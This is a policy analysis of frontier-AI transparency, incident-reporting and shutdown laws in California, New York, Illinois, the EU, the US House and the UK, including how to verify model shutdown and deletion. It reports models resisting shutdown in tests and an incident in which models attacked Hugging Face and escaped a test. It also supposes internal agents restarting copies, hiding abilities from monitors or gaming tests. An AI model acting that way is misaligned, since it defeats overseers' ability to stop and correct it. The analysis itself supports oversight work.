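This helps more when the document is specific. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if an alert signals a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An inspector with the logs could check whether a team paused when an alert stayed open for 40 minutes. The monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers, an expense that a company interested only in appearances would probably avoid.

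OpenAI has made larger sacrifices too. In August 2026 it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence about its models' behaviour, and it later held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions suggest that internal standards can restrain a company. But OpenAI made them after a very public failure, and it judged its own evidence. A company under less scrutiny might have decided it already had enough evidence.

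The reply is therefore fairly convincing for claims about procedures, but much less so for the overall probability of a catastrophe, because almost nothing short of a catastrophe could contradict that estimate. If the imagined company filed only its figure of 1 in 100,000, the charge of paper compliance would be fair. But if it also had to file the claims in the table, and someone published even one way around the filter, the company would have to explain why it still believed the figure.

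## What present laws already require

Three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and the European Union regulates them under its AI Act. All these laws cover safety procedures, but only a voluntary European code, which companies can follow to show they comply with the Act, calls for anything like a capability prediction. None of the texts requires a developer to file a shutdown plan.

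| Law | Capability prediction | Safety procedures | Shutdown or deletion | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | None | Framework; risk summary at each release; regular summaries of risk from internal use | None | Office of Emergency Services, for internal-use summaries and incidents | Framework and release reports, with redactions |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | None | As in California | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California |
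| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027; audits from 2028) | None | As in California, plus a yearly audit | None | Emergency management agency; attorney general | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model will cross a compute line | Duty to assess and reduce risks | None | European Commission | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Estimated time of reaching the next risk tier | Framework and model report | Partial: a register of stored copies; withdrawal from the market | AI Office, part of the Commission | Summaries, where necessary |

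### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has a dangerous capability, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk from models that only its own staff use.

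The law leaves the content of the framework almost entirely to the company. For example, a framework must describe the company's approach to using outside testers, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside testing. A company that writes a vague framework also makes fewer specific commitments that it could violate.

The company must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use.

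A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, the same gap that weakened Executive Order 14110. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring the framework to explain how the company assesses risk from internal use, and by letting the state seek a fine if the company doesn't do what its framework describes.

California requires a developer's framework to explain how the company will recognise a dangerous capability, but not when it expects one. A company could start training a model in March and finish in September without telling the state that it saw a 70% chance the model would be able to exploit unknown flaws in server software. The legislature probably left predictions out because it was mostly writing existing industry practice into law. It noted in its findings that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, and none of them appears to have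 been publishing dated predictions.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception is sensible, but it would probably protect executives like those in the biological weapons scenario, who sincerely believed in safeguards that didn't work. Whether their belief was reasonable would depend on how seriously they had taken their own scientists' objections.

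### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53, so it also doesn't require developers to report capability predictions. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's copy of the state code.

New York gives officials somewhat more control than California does. A new office must agree to the schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas a Californian company only has to announce one. A large developer also can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's owners and three people whom officials can contact. The office can decide what else the statement must contain, so it might try to request capability predictions. That would be hard to justify, since everything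 the law itself lists is about ownership and contacts.

Illinois followed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state to impose such duties and the first to require a yearly independent third-party audit. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

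The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, describes how the audits would work. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the later text, lists the same main duties. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on its findings. It sees unredacted documents, though the developer may make it read them on the premises and restrict note-taking. It then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.

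State officials may see less than the auditor does. The company sends them a redacted copy of the report, and if they ask for more, it may still redact trade secrets and security details. (Another clause refers to unredacted copies in officials' possession, so the drafting is unclear.)

At the imagined company, an auditor could confirm that the safety team had tested the model every two weeks and that only twelve people had access to the weights. The auditor could also object if the company's risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 was plainly misleading, but would not have to produce a better estimate or decide whether that risk was acceptable.

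### The European Union's two kinds of forecast

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. A training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations spread evenly over six months would pass the EU threshold after about 15 days, but the developer knows its plan in advance, so its notice could be due before training starts.

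This is a prediction only of compute, so officials learn that a large model is coming but not what it will be able to do.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further. It is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU AI Act, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter. A developer that doesn't sign the Code is still bound by the Act but can show compliance in another way.

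Under the Code, a developer divides each major risk into tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. In its framework, the developer must estimate when it "reasonably" foresees having a model that reaches a higher tier than any of its current models. It must justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

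The Code's requirement to make these estimates is the closest existing rule to the capability prediction in the 2024 proposal. The Code requires tiers for weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so the estimates must cover at least those four dangers. The wording refers to models the developer will "have", so it seems to include models never released outside the company. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample written for an imaginary developer, puts these estimates under their own heading.

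The estimates could also reach officials early enough to be useful, with around five months of training left. If the imagined company settles its training plan on February 15, 2027, it must notify the Commission by March 1. It must then confirm its framework within four weeks of giving notice and give the AI Office access within five business days after that, so officials would have the estimate by about April 5.

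One weakness of the clause, though, is that it lets a developer give either a probability distribution or a range of times. If the developer files "between 2027 and 2030", officials can't tell whether it thinks the chance of reaching the tier in 2027 is 5% or 60%. If it files 10% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2030, officials can score each number against what happens. If the developer then reaches the tier in October 2028, the three Brier scores are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01.

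Developers also define their own tiers, so two companies with equally capable models could report very different dates because one had set its next tier much higher. The AI Office would have to compare the definitions before it could compare the dates. A company could even replace a worrying date with a later one by redefining the tier, although it would have to record and explain the change.

A developer should keep its framework up to date, but need only reassess it every 12 months unless something prompts an earlier review. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold over those 12 months.

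A second forward-looking requirement is that when a model goes on sale, the developer must describe how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, and how future models may differ in what they can do and how they tend to behave. The description need only be "high-level", so a company could probably comply by writing that it expects better coding and longer tasks, which is too vague for officials to score.

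### What the AI Office learns about safety procedures

A signatory must also give the AI Office a model report, normally by the day it puts the model on the market. The report has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the signatory must update the report. This is close to a safety case, and the named conditions serve the same purpose as the last column in the imagined company's table of claims.

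The Code requires much more detail about test results than the American laws do. A developer must explain how it ran and scored each relevant test and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques. A reader of a report with these details would have had a reasonable chance of noticing that problem, but someone who received only the summaries that SB 53 requires might not have.

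The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. But the Code does not require the developer to wait for approval, and a developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it files a shorter one immediately. Officials might therefore receive the test details three weeks after the model's public release.

The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. It may express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical" rather than as probabilities. The Code does require a safety margin in case of mistakes, for example if the tests missed an ability or somebody gets around the safeguards. None of these laws includes a risk limit set by a regulator, like the one Wasil and colleagues proposed.

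### Why the shutdown column is nearly empty

The state laws require a company's framework to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A careful company might include its shutdown plan, but another could describe only whom it would notify. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but SB 53 does not include that requirement.

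The AI Act doesn't require such a filing either, but it lets the Commission tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawing a model from the market stops customers from using it, but the developer may still be running copies internally, which are the source of danger in the loss-of-control scenario.

The Code includes parts of a shutdown plan. Developers must assess the risk of losing the ability to shut down a model. They should also keep a secure internal register of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights, or achieve the same result by other means. The register would be useful in an emergency because nobody can delete every copy of a model without knowing where the copies are.

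However, the register stays inside the company, and the Code doesn't require the rest of the plan. The company would not have to name the two duty officers, promise to stop every copy within 30 minutes or hold a rehearsal. The Code mentions securely deleting weights only as a point at which the company's duty to protect them ends.

### Which incidents are reportable

All three states define a critical safety incident narrowly and in essentially the same way. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if it was meant to subvert the developer's controls, happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

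| Event | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 5 days |
| A model deceives its developer as described above, without causing harm | 15 days | 72 hours | No fixed deadline |
| One person dies after misuse of a model the developer still controls | No report | No report | 10 days |
| A model causes serious, irreversible disruption to a power grid | 15 days, if the harm is catastrophic | 72 hours, if the harm is catastrophic | 2 days |

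California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's and Illinois's can start as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. The state laws also require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The first row of the table matters most for national security. In the 2024 paper's theft scenario, the developer would not have to report to any state official until somebody was hurt, unless it recognised an imminent danger to life from some other reportable event. Moran's federal bill would make the theft itself reportable.

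### Anthropic's policy compared with SB 53

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers much of what California now requires in a framework, including dangerous levels of capability, the safeguards that should apply at those levels and who decides whether an assessment is adequate.

In some respects Anthropic's policy goes well beyond SB 53, partly because the law requires so little. SB 53 has no equivalent of the "strong argument" that Anthropic expects to make at each threshold, and it doesn't require a company to explain why a model's benefits justify the remaining risk.

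Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, while California's default for internal-use summaries is every three months. If Anthropic published Risk Reports only twice a year, it would need to send the state separate summaries or tell the state that it had chosen a longer schedule.

SB 53 gives a company's framework legal force but makes it fairly easy to weaken. A company whose framework contained a commitment to pause, like the one Anthropic gave up in February 2026, could drop it as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Until it made the change, the state could fine it for breaking the commitment.

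### Compliance and enforcement so far

The public can read the frameworks and release reports, including OpenAI's framework of May 2026. The more informative filings are confidential. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public-records law. Its first annual report on incidents is not due until January 1, 2027, New York's is due in 2028, and Illinois's is due in 2029.

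California's report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. With so few companies and such a narrow definition, the total could easily be zero, and readers would not know whether the year had been safe or companies had failed to report.

Violations are also hard to discover. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the Washington advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the California attorney general's suspicions. The text of SB 53 mostly supports this view, since it creates no inspectors and requires no audits. Illinois's audits are a direct response to this problem, but they will not begin for another year.

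SB 53 protects employees who warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger, which would have given the worried staff in the loss-of-control story someone to report to. The new protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who trained the model would have to rely on older laws, which mainly protect reports of legal violations.

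The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. New York and Illinois can seek up to $3 million for later violations. The AI Act allows up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these models only since August 2026, so there has been little time for a case to develop. In California and New York, developers below the revenue threshold must still report incidents, but the penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

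California may pass incident reports to the federal government but doesn't have to, so even a perfect state filing might not reach anyone responsible for national security. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents directly to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review (2026). The National Law Review expects state laws to remain the baseline for compliance, because Democrats, who won both chambers in November, generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed, and President Trump can veto stricter federal rules.

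## Showing that a model can be shut down or deleted

In its March filing, the imagined company promised that either of two duty officers could stop the training run and every copy of the model on its servers within 30 minutes. Lawmakers in California, Washington and London have all tried to require something like this capacity. The company's plan doesn't cover copies on other companies' servers, and an official couldn't tell from it whether the January rehearsal stopped the whole system or one rack of machines.

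### Slowing, cutting off, stopping and erasing

A developer usually runs a popular model as many copies at once. Each copy is the same set of weights loaded onto its own group of chips, and software in front of the copies sends each request to one that is free. The developer can intervene in several ways, with very different results:

| Action | What the developer does | What continues | How to undo it |
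|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Limits the rate of requests or the number of chips | Everything, at a lower rate | Lift the limit |
| Cutting off users | Refuses requests from some or all customers | Training, and the company's own use of the model | Restore access |
| Stopping every copy | Halts training and ends every running copy it controls | Nothing it controls, but the weights stay in storage | Load the weights again |
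| Erasing the weights | Destroys every stored copy it holds | Copies that other people hold | Train the model again |

Slowing a model down mostly delays an attack. If an attack takes 10,000 requests and the model handles 1,000 of the attacker's requests an hour, the attack takes ten hours. At a tenth of that speed, it takes more than four days. Ordinary customers still get some service.

Developers already cut off individual users by banning their accounts, and they can also cut off everyone. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this with two models in June 2026, after the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access. But cutting off all users, like withdrawing a model from the market, leaves the company's internal copies running.

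In most emergencies the urgent step is to stop every running copy of the model, because weights in storage can't do anything. Deleting the weights guards against someone later stealing them or restarting the model.

### What has to stop

Suppose that by November the imagined company has 30,000 running copies of its finished model. Of these, 22,000 serve the public, 5,000 run on a partner's cloud and 3,000 work inside the company as agents that write code and run experiments. The company is also training a successor.

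If the duty officer's command stops 99.9% of the 30,000 copies, 30 are still running. They would be a nuisance if they were answering customers' questions about recipes, but a serious problem if they were internal agents with access to the weights and spare chips, because they could start new copies. If their number doubled every hour, it would pass 30,000 again in ten hours. A plan should therefore include how long it takes to stop the last copy and which copies are usually last.

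Ordinary engineering also makes shutdown harder. Large computing clusters run software that detects when a program has stopped and starts a replacement, which is useful when a machine breaks. In an emergency, this software could restart copies of the model as fast as the duty officer stopped them, so the company has to switch off the restart software first.

Training is fairly easy to stop because the company saves the partly trained model at regular intervals and can resume from the last save. If a six-month run costs $120 million, an hour of idle machines costs about $27,000. But each save is another copy of the weights that the company would need to erase if it had to delete the model.

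The copies on the partner's cloud depend on the partner's staff, so the developer may have to telephone them to ask for a shutdown, though it may be able to send the command itself. The original plan covered only copies "on the company's servers", which left out a sixth of the copies now running.

Some effects of an agent's actions will also outlast it. An agent can leave a program running on another machine, schedule a task for next week or create a new password for itself. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, supports shutdown laws in principle, but he notes in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that if an agent has already broken into a network, stopping it does not close the way in. A good plan must therefore also cancel the passwords and access keys the agents held, and keep a record of the outside systems they touched.

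### Who can give the order

The imagined company lets either duty officer act alone. If each has a 90% chance of answering an alarm within ten minutes, independently of the other, at least one will do so 99% of the time. If both had to agree, the company would get a prompt decision only 81% of the time.

Requiring both officers to approve a shutdown, however, makes it harder for an intruder to trigger one. Marlin warned that a shutdown button at every major AI company would be a target for anyone who wanted to steal it, fake the order or hold it for ransom. If an intruder has a 2% chance each year of stealing each officer's login, the company faces a risk of about 4% a year when one login is enough and 0.04% when the intruder needs both. A company could reasonably let one officer stop internal agents and training, where a false alarm costs only money, but require two to cut off a service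 that hospitals use.

The officers also need permission to act without asking the chief executive. In the loss-of-control story, management refused to slow down, so a switch that only management could use would have gone unused.

Finally, the shutdown command has to travel by a route that the model cannot block. Models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests. This doesn't show that a deployed model would, but it is a good reason not to send the command through software that the model's agents maintain.

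### What would count as proof

An official testing the plan would begin with an inventory of every running copy of the model. The company's own list isn't enough, because it may omit some copies, but the official can check it against separate records of hardware and electricity use. If each copy uses eight chips, 30,000 copies need 240,000 chips. If the official estimates from power meters and cloud bills that 244,000 chips are busy, the company has to explain the other 4,000, which could run 500 more copies. Those chips may have a harmless use, such as processing data.

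The company should then run a timed drill. An outsider should choose when it happens, because staff who know the date will be ready for it. The drill should use the live system where possible. Stopping training and internal agents causes little disruption, and for public services the company could stop one region at a time while others take the traffic. Stopping regions one at a time doesn't test whether everything can stop at once, so some doubt will remain.

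Drills are also too rare for their success rate alone to establish much. Ten successes in a row cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a switch that fails about a quarter of the time. Drills mostly test people and machinery, and a model that behaves well in one might behave differently if it had some reason to keep running. Inspectors would learn more by deliberately breaking parts of the shutdown system during a drill, for instance by disabling the main command halfway through.

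If a developer's main shutdown command and its backup each fail one time in 20, and for unrelated reasons, both will fail together one time in 400. If both need the same login system, an outage there disables both, so the backup adds little protection. Cutting the power or the network to the machines is a good backup because it shares few parts with a software command.

The plan also needs a rule for restarting. A company losing millions of dollars a day will find reasons to believe it has fixed the problem, so someone other than the person responsible for revenue should have to approve the restart.

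With these points included, the company's filing might look like this (the figures are again invented):

- *Copies.* 30,000, including 5,000 on a partner's cloud. An outside firm compared the list with power and billing records on November 2.
- *Authority.* Either duty officer can stop training and internal agents. Both must agree to stop the public service.
- *Drill.* Unannounced, on November 9. The command stopped 99.9% of internal agents in 22 minutes. The last three took 71 minutes, because a test machine was missing from the list.
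- *Backup.* Staff at each site can cut the network by hand. They did so at one site in 14 minutes.
- *Restart.* The head of safety must approve a written account of the cause.

This is less flattering than the original filing but much more useful. A company discovers a fault like the one with the test machine only by trying to shut down or delete the model.

### The clause in SB 1047

California came closest to requiring a document showing that a model can be shut down or deleted. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the model's training and operation, along with the operation of every copy or modified version that the developer controlled.

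The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol detailing how it would meet this requirement and under what conditions it would shut the model down. It would have sent the state's attorney general a redacted copy, and the full text on request. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it, and from 2026 an independent auditor would have checked every year. In effect, this was the third disclosure in the 2024 proposal with an auditor added.

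The bill still had gaps. It did not define "promptly" or require a shutdown drill, and an auditor could have accepted a switch that nobody had ever used. Fines for developers would have applied only if a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model whose training compute cost $120 million, fines could have reached $12 million for a first violation (10% of that cost) and $36 million for each later one (30%). The attorney general could also have asked a court to order the developer to comply.

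The bill's best idea for shutdown, which has attracted less attention, was to require companies that rent out large computing clusters to have their own way to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models. This would have given the partner's cloud in the example a way to shut down the model without the developer's help.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only large, expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He agreed that safety protocols were necessary and did not mention the shutdown clause. The veto is therefore weak evidence that a shutdown duty is politically impossible, although California left such a duty out of the law it passed a year later.

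### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who also wrote the incident-reporting bill, introduced the federal bill in the House on July 23, 2026. OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets all of these tests:

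- it runs an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million;
- it offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days to revise these definitions and would then update them every year. Unless the department changed them, the revenue test would exempt a company with no sales in the previous year, whatever its model could do.

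Companies covered by the bill would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The text doesn't mention training or define a shutdown. A half-trained model might also fall outside the $100 million test, since on a literal reading the imagined company's $120 million run would meet it only in its sixth month.

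The department would have to consider requiring graduated responses, matched to how severe and immediate the danger was. A company might reduce a model's speed or computing power, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, or move customers to an earlier version. This is more sensible than relying on a single off switch. The timetable is odd, though, because the binding rules are due after 90 days and the agency's voluntary standards on how to shut a model down are due after 180.

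The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended model conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. It also includes a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The definition's main strength is that it would let officials act before anyone was hurt.

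The last category is also very broad. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault is, in a sense, pursuing an unintended goal. The bill's examples are all more serious, such as a model disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting or getting unauthorised access to its own weights. But the category isn't limited to these examples, so a cautious company might report thousands of trivial cases.

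Events during structured testing don't count. This exception keeps ordinary safety research out of the reporting system, but it makes it unclear whether the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test, counts. The department could argue that the exception ended when the models escaped.

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, whereas SB 1047 allowed 72 hours. If a company takes the full 15 days to report that a model evaded its monitors, officials with the power to order an immediate shutdown may not know until then that they have a reason to.

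An order would take effect at once. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. If it didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Once the company confirmed that it had obeyed, the department would have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical records. The bill doesn't require a shutdown drill or the filing of a shutdown plan, so officials might not learn that a shutdown mechanism didn't work until they ordered a company to use it.

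The penalties are up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earns $20 billion a year from one model takes in about $55 million a day, so it would lose less money by paying even the larger fine than by shutting the model down. It would have other reasons to obey, since the attorney general could take it to court and its customers would be paying attention.

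Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of several advocacy groups that support the bill. He said that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut down a system that gets out of control. His claim is consistent with existing law, which contains almost no shutdown requirements. The companies may well have the ability already, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own statements.

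### The British amendment

In *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) proposed adding a clause to a British cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in one. His eleven supporters were Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs and one independent. The clause was before the House of Commons on June 16 (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), but the Commons did not add it to the bill.

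Lord Clement-Jones then proposed a wider version in the House of Lords, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Sobel's version put the practical duties only on data-centre operators. The Lords version also put them on companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale. This makes sense because a data-centre operator may not know which customer's machines are running a given model.

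This is the only one of the three texts that would require regular emergency exercises. Operators and AI companies would need equipment to carry out an order and a secure channel for receiving it. Before they could resume, they would also have to investigate the cause of the incident, report it and take steps to prevent another. Breaking these rules could bring up to two years in prison. This is probably a stronger deterrent than the American fines, because an executive can't treat a prison sentence as a business expense.

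The threshold for using the power is higher than in the American bill. Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a breach or failure in an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Evidence that a model had deceived its developer would not be enough. Ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If they or their officials closed premises or turned systems off themselves to enforce the rules, the High Court could cancel the action or order compensation.

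Britain's power to shut down a model is limited when the model runs abroad. Ministers can send an inspector to a data centre outside London, but a British user's question may go to a machine in Virginia. The Lords version would let ministers direct the company that deploys the model, but this would be harder to enforce against a foreign company. Supporters reply that some control is better than none. The founder of ControlAI, a campaign group, argues that Britain will never be truly sovereign in AI if it cannot shut down a model that threatens its security, Computer Weekly reports.

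### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

All three texts are about stopping models. The 2024 proposal also mentioned deleting them, and proving deletion is a harder problem.

The imagined company's model has 400 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The company can show an inspector that it has deleted the file from three backup sites, but it cannot show that no copy exists elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in this respect because they can weigh material to check whether any is missing, whereas copying a file leaves the original intact.

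Inspectors can still collect evidence that makes a hidden copy less likely. For example, they can check a custody log, which automatically records every person or program that reads the weights. If the log shows 14 complete readings and the company can account for only 13, the inspector can investigate the other one. An insider with enough access might alter the log, but sending each entry immediately to an outside party makes that much harder.

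The company can also limit how fast data leaves the building over its network, though this would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. At 10 gigabytes a day, sending out the whole 800-gigabyte file would take 80 days. A thief could compress the weights to a quarter of that size, with some loss of quality, and would still need 20 days.

Encryption provides the strongest evidence that a model can be deleted. If the company stores its weights only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups. Destroying the key could take seconds, whereas the original plan allowed a day. An inspector would have to establish that the company never stored an unencrypted copy and never duplicated the key, which is easier than searching for a file that could be anywhere. Keeping the key in a hardware device that can use it without revealing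 it would help show that nobody had duplicated it.

However, chips normally need the weights in readable form to run the model, and somebody with deep access to the machines could copy them then. Some newer AI chips reduce this risk because they can keep the weights encrypted even in memory. Making a model easy to destroy also creates a risk, because an intruder who could destroy the key could wipe out a $120 million model as easily as the company could.

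The last piece of evidence is a sworn statement in which an executive certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the company has destroyed every copy of the model. The statement doesn't prove that the copies are gone, but it makes a named person criminally liable for lying and gives any employee who knows of another copy a specific claim to contradict.

### The Everalbum precedent

American regulators have already accepted this kind of proof. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The commission alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos from people who had deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the facial-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures, and to confirm the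 deletion in a sworn statement. The commission also ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms in 2019 and required the same of WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 after a case about children's data.

These orders show that an American agency can make a company delete its training data and everything derived from it, including the trained model. An order to delete a frontier model would need to be as broad, covering checkpoints saved during training, modified versions, and perhaps smaller models the company trained on the original's answers.

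The precedent is of limited use for emergencies. The commission was punishing Everalbum for deception and taking away what the company had gained by misusing data. A copy kept by mistake would have harmed some people's privacy, but nobody could have used it to attack a power grid. A sworn statement is adequate proof when a leftover copy does limited harm, but officials would also want the logs and the destruction of the keys for a model that could help to kill thousands of people.

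### Deleting the evidence

Deleting a model also makes it harder to find out what went wrong. After an incident, investigators would want to run the model again under controlled conditions to learn whether it had deceived its developer and whether other models have the same fault. Victims who sue would want the same evidence. A company could delete the model to hide that evidence and claim it did so for safety.

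The U.S. House of Representatives bill favors preserving evidence over deleting a model. A company that receives an emergency order must keep the weights and records of what the system did, with no exceptions. A company that destroyed a stopped model to prevent foreign hackers from finishing a theft in progress would apparently break the law and risk a fine of $20 million a day.

That rule suits most emergencies, because a stopped model in well-guarded storage is not very dangerous, but it should have an exception for imminent theft. A compromise for other cases, which none of the three texts includes, would be for the company to erase every copy except one, encrypt that copy, and split the key into three parts, any two of which could open it. The company, the department and a court would hold one part each. No one could restart the model or destroy the evidence alone, and the court could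 order the last copy destroyed once the investigation was over.

### Published and stolen models

The most common objection to a shutdown duty concerns open-weight models. Once 50,000 people have downloaded a model, its developer can shut down only its own copies. Marlin says a federal law would not stop bad actors, who can use "open or foreign copies no US order can reach", and concludes that the law would control providers but not crime.

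He is right about the reach of such a law. SB 1047 was explicitly limited to copies that the developer controlled. The federal bill is less clear. It requires a company to be able to shut down a covered system "of such covered entity", and it directs officials to consider how developers make weights available. If officials decided that the requirement included downloaded copies, no developer could comply, and the rule would amount to a ban on publishing the most expensive models. Researchers and small companies that rely on open-weight models would have good reason to object, especially since an agency would have created the ban through its interpretation, without a vote.

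Supporters of the bill can partly answer this by noting that the most capable models are mostly closed. AISI found that the best open-weight model was several months behind at hacking. A shutdown duty that applies only to providers therefore covers the most dangerous systems while nobody else has them. It also covers accidents, when the provider wants to stop its model and needs a way to do so.

A reporting duty suits open-weight models better than a shutdown duty does, because a developer could truthfully report that it will not be able to stop the model after release. In the biological weapons scenario, officials who received that report before publication would have known that the safeguards had to work for as long as anyone kept a copy. They would still have needed some power to delay the release.

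Stolen weights put officials in a similar position without any warning. The developer can't shut down a copy running on the thief's machines, and the federal bill doesn't count theft by humans as a covered incident, although it does count a model's unauthorised access to its own weights. A duty on cloud companies like the one in SB 1047 would help if the thief rented computers from a company that recognised the model, but it wouldn't reach a foreign government with its own data centres. The inventory of stored copies is the part of a shutdown filing that is useful against theft, because a company that knows where its weights are has a better chance of guarding them and noticing when somebody takes them.

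### Models that hospitals and utilities depend on

Shutting down a model can also do harm. Suppose 40 hospitals use the imagined company's model to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. If the company stops every copy at 2 a.m., patients may die. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and the federal bill would require officials to consider it when they write the rules.

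In Computer Weekly, Marlin also complains that it is unclear who would order a shutdown, how quickly they would act, and what would follow if a mistaken order disabled an essential service. The federal bill partly addresses this, since it specifies who decides and how a company can appeal. But a company that used its full 48 hours might wait seven days for the department's answer, with the model off throughout. The bill offers no compensation to the company or the hospitals if the alarm was false. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) also raises the problem of continuity for businesses that rely on these models.

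The British power could be even less targeted. Closing a data centre to stop a dangerous model would also shut down everything else hosted there, which may include hospitals' patient records and a water company's control software. Ministers would do better to order the shutdown of the AI system alone whenever they could identify it.

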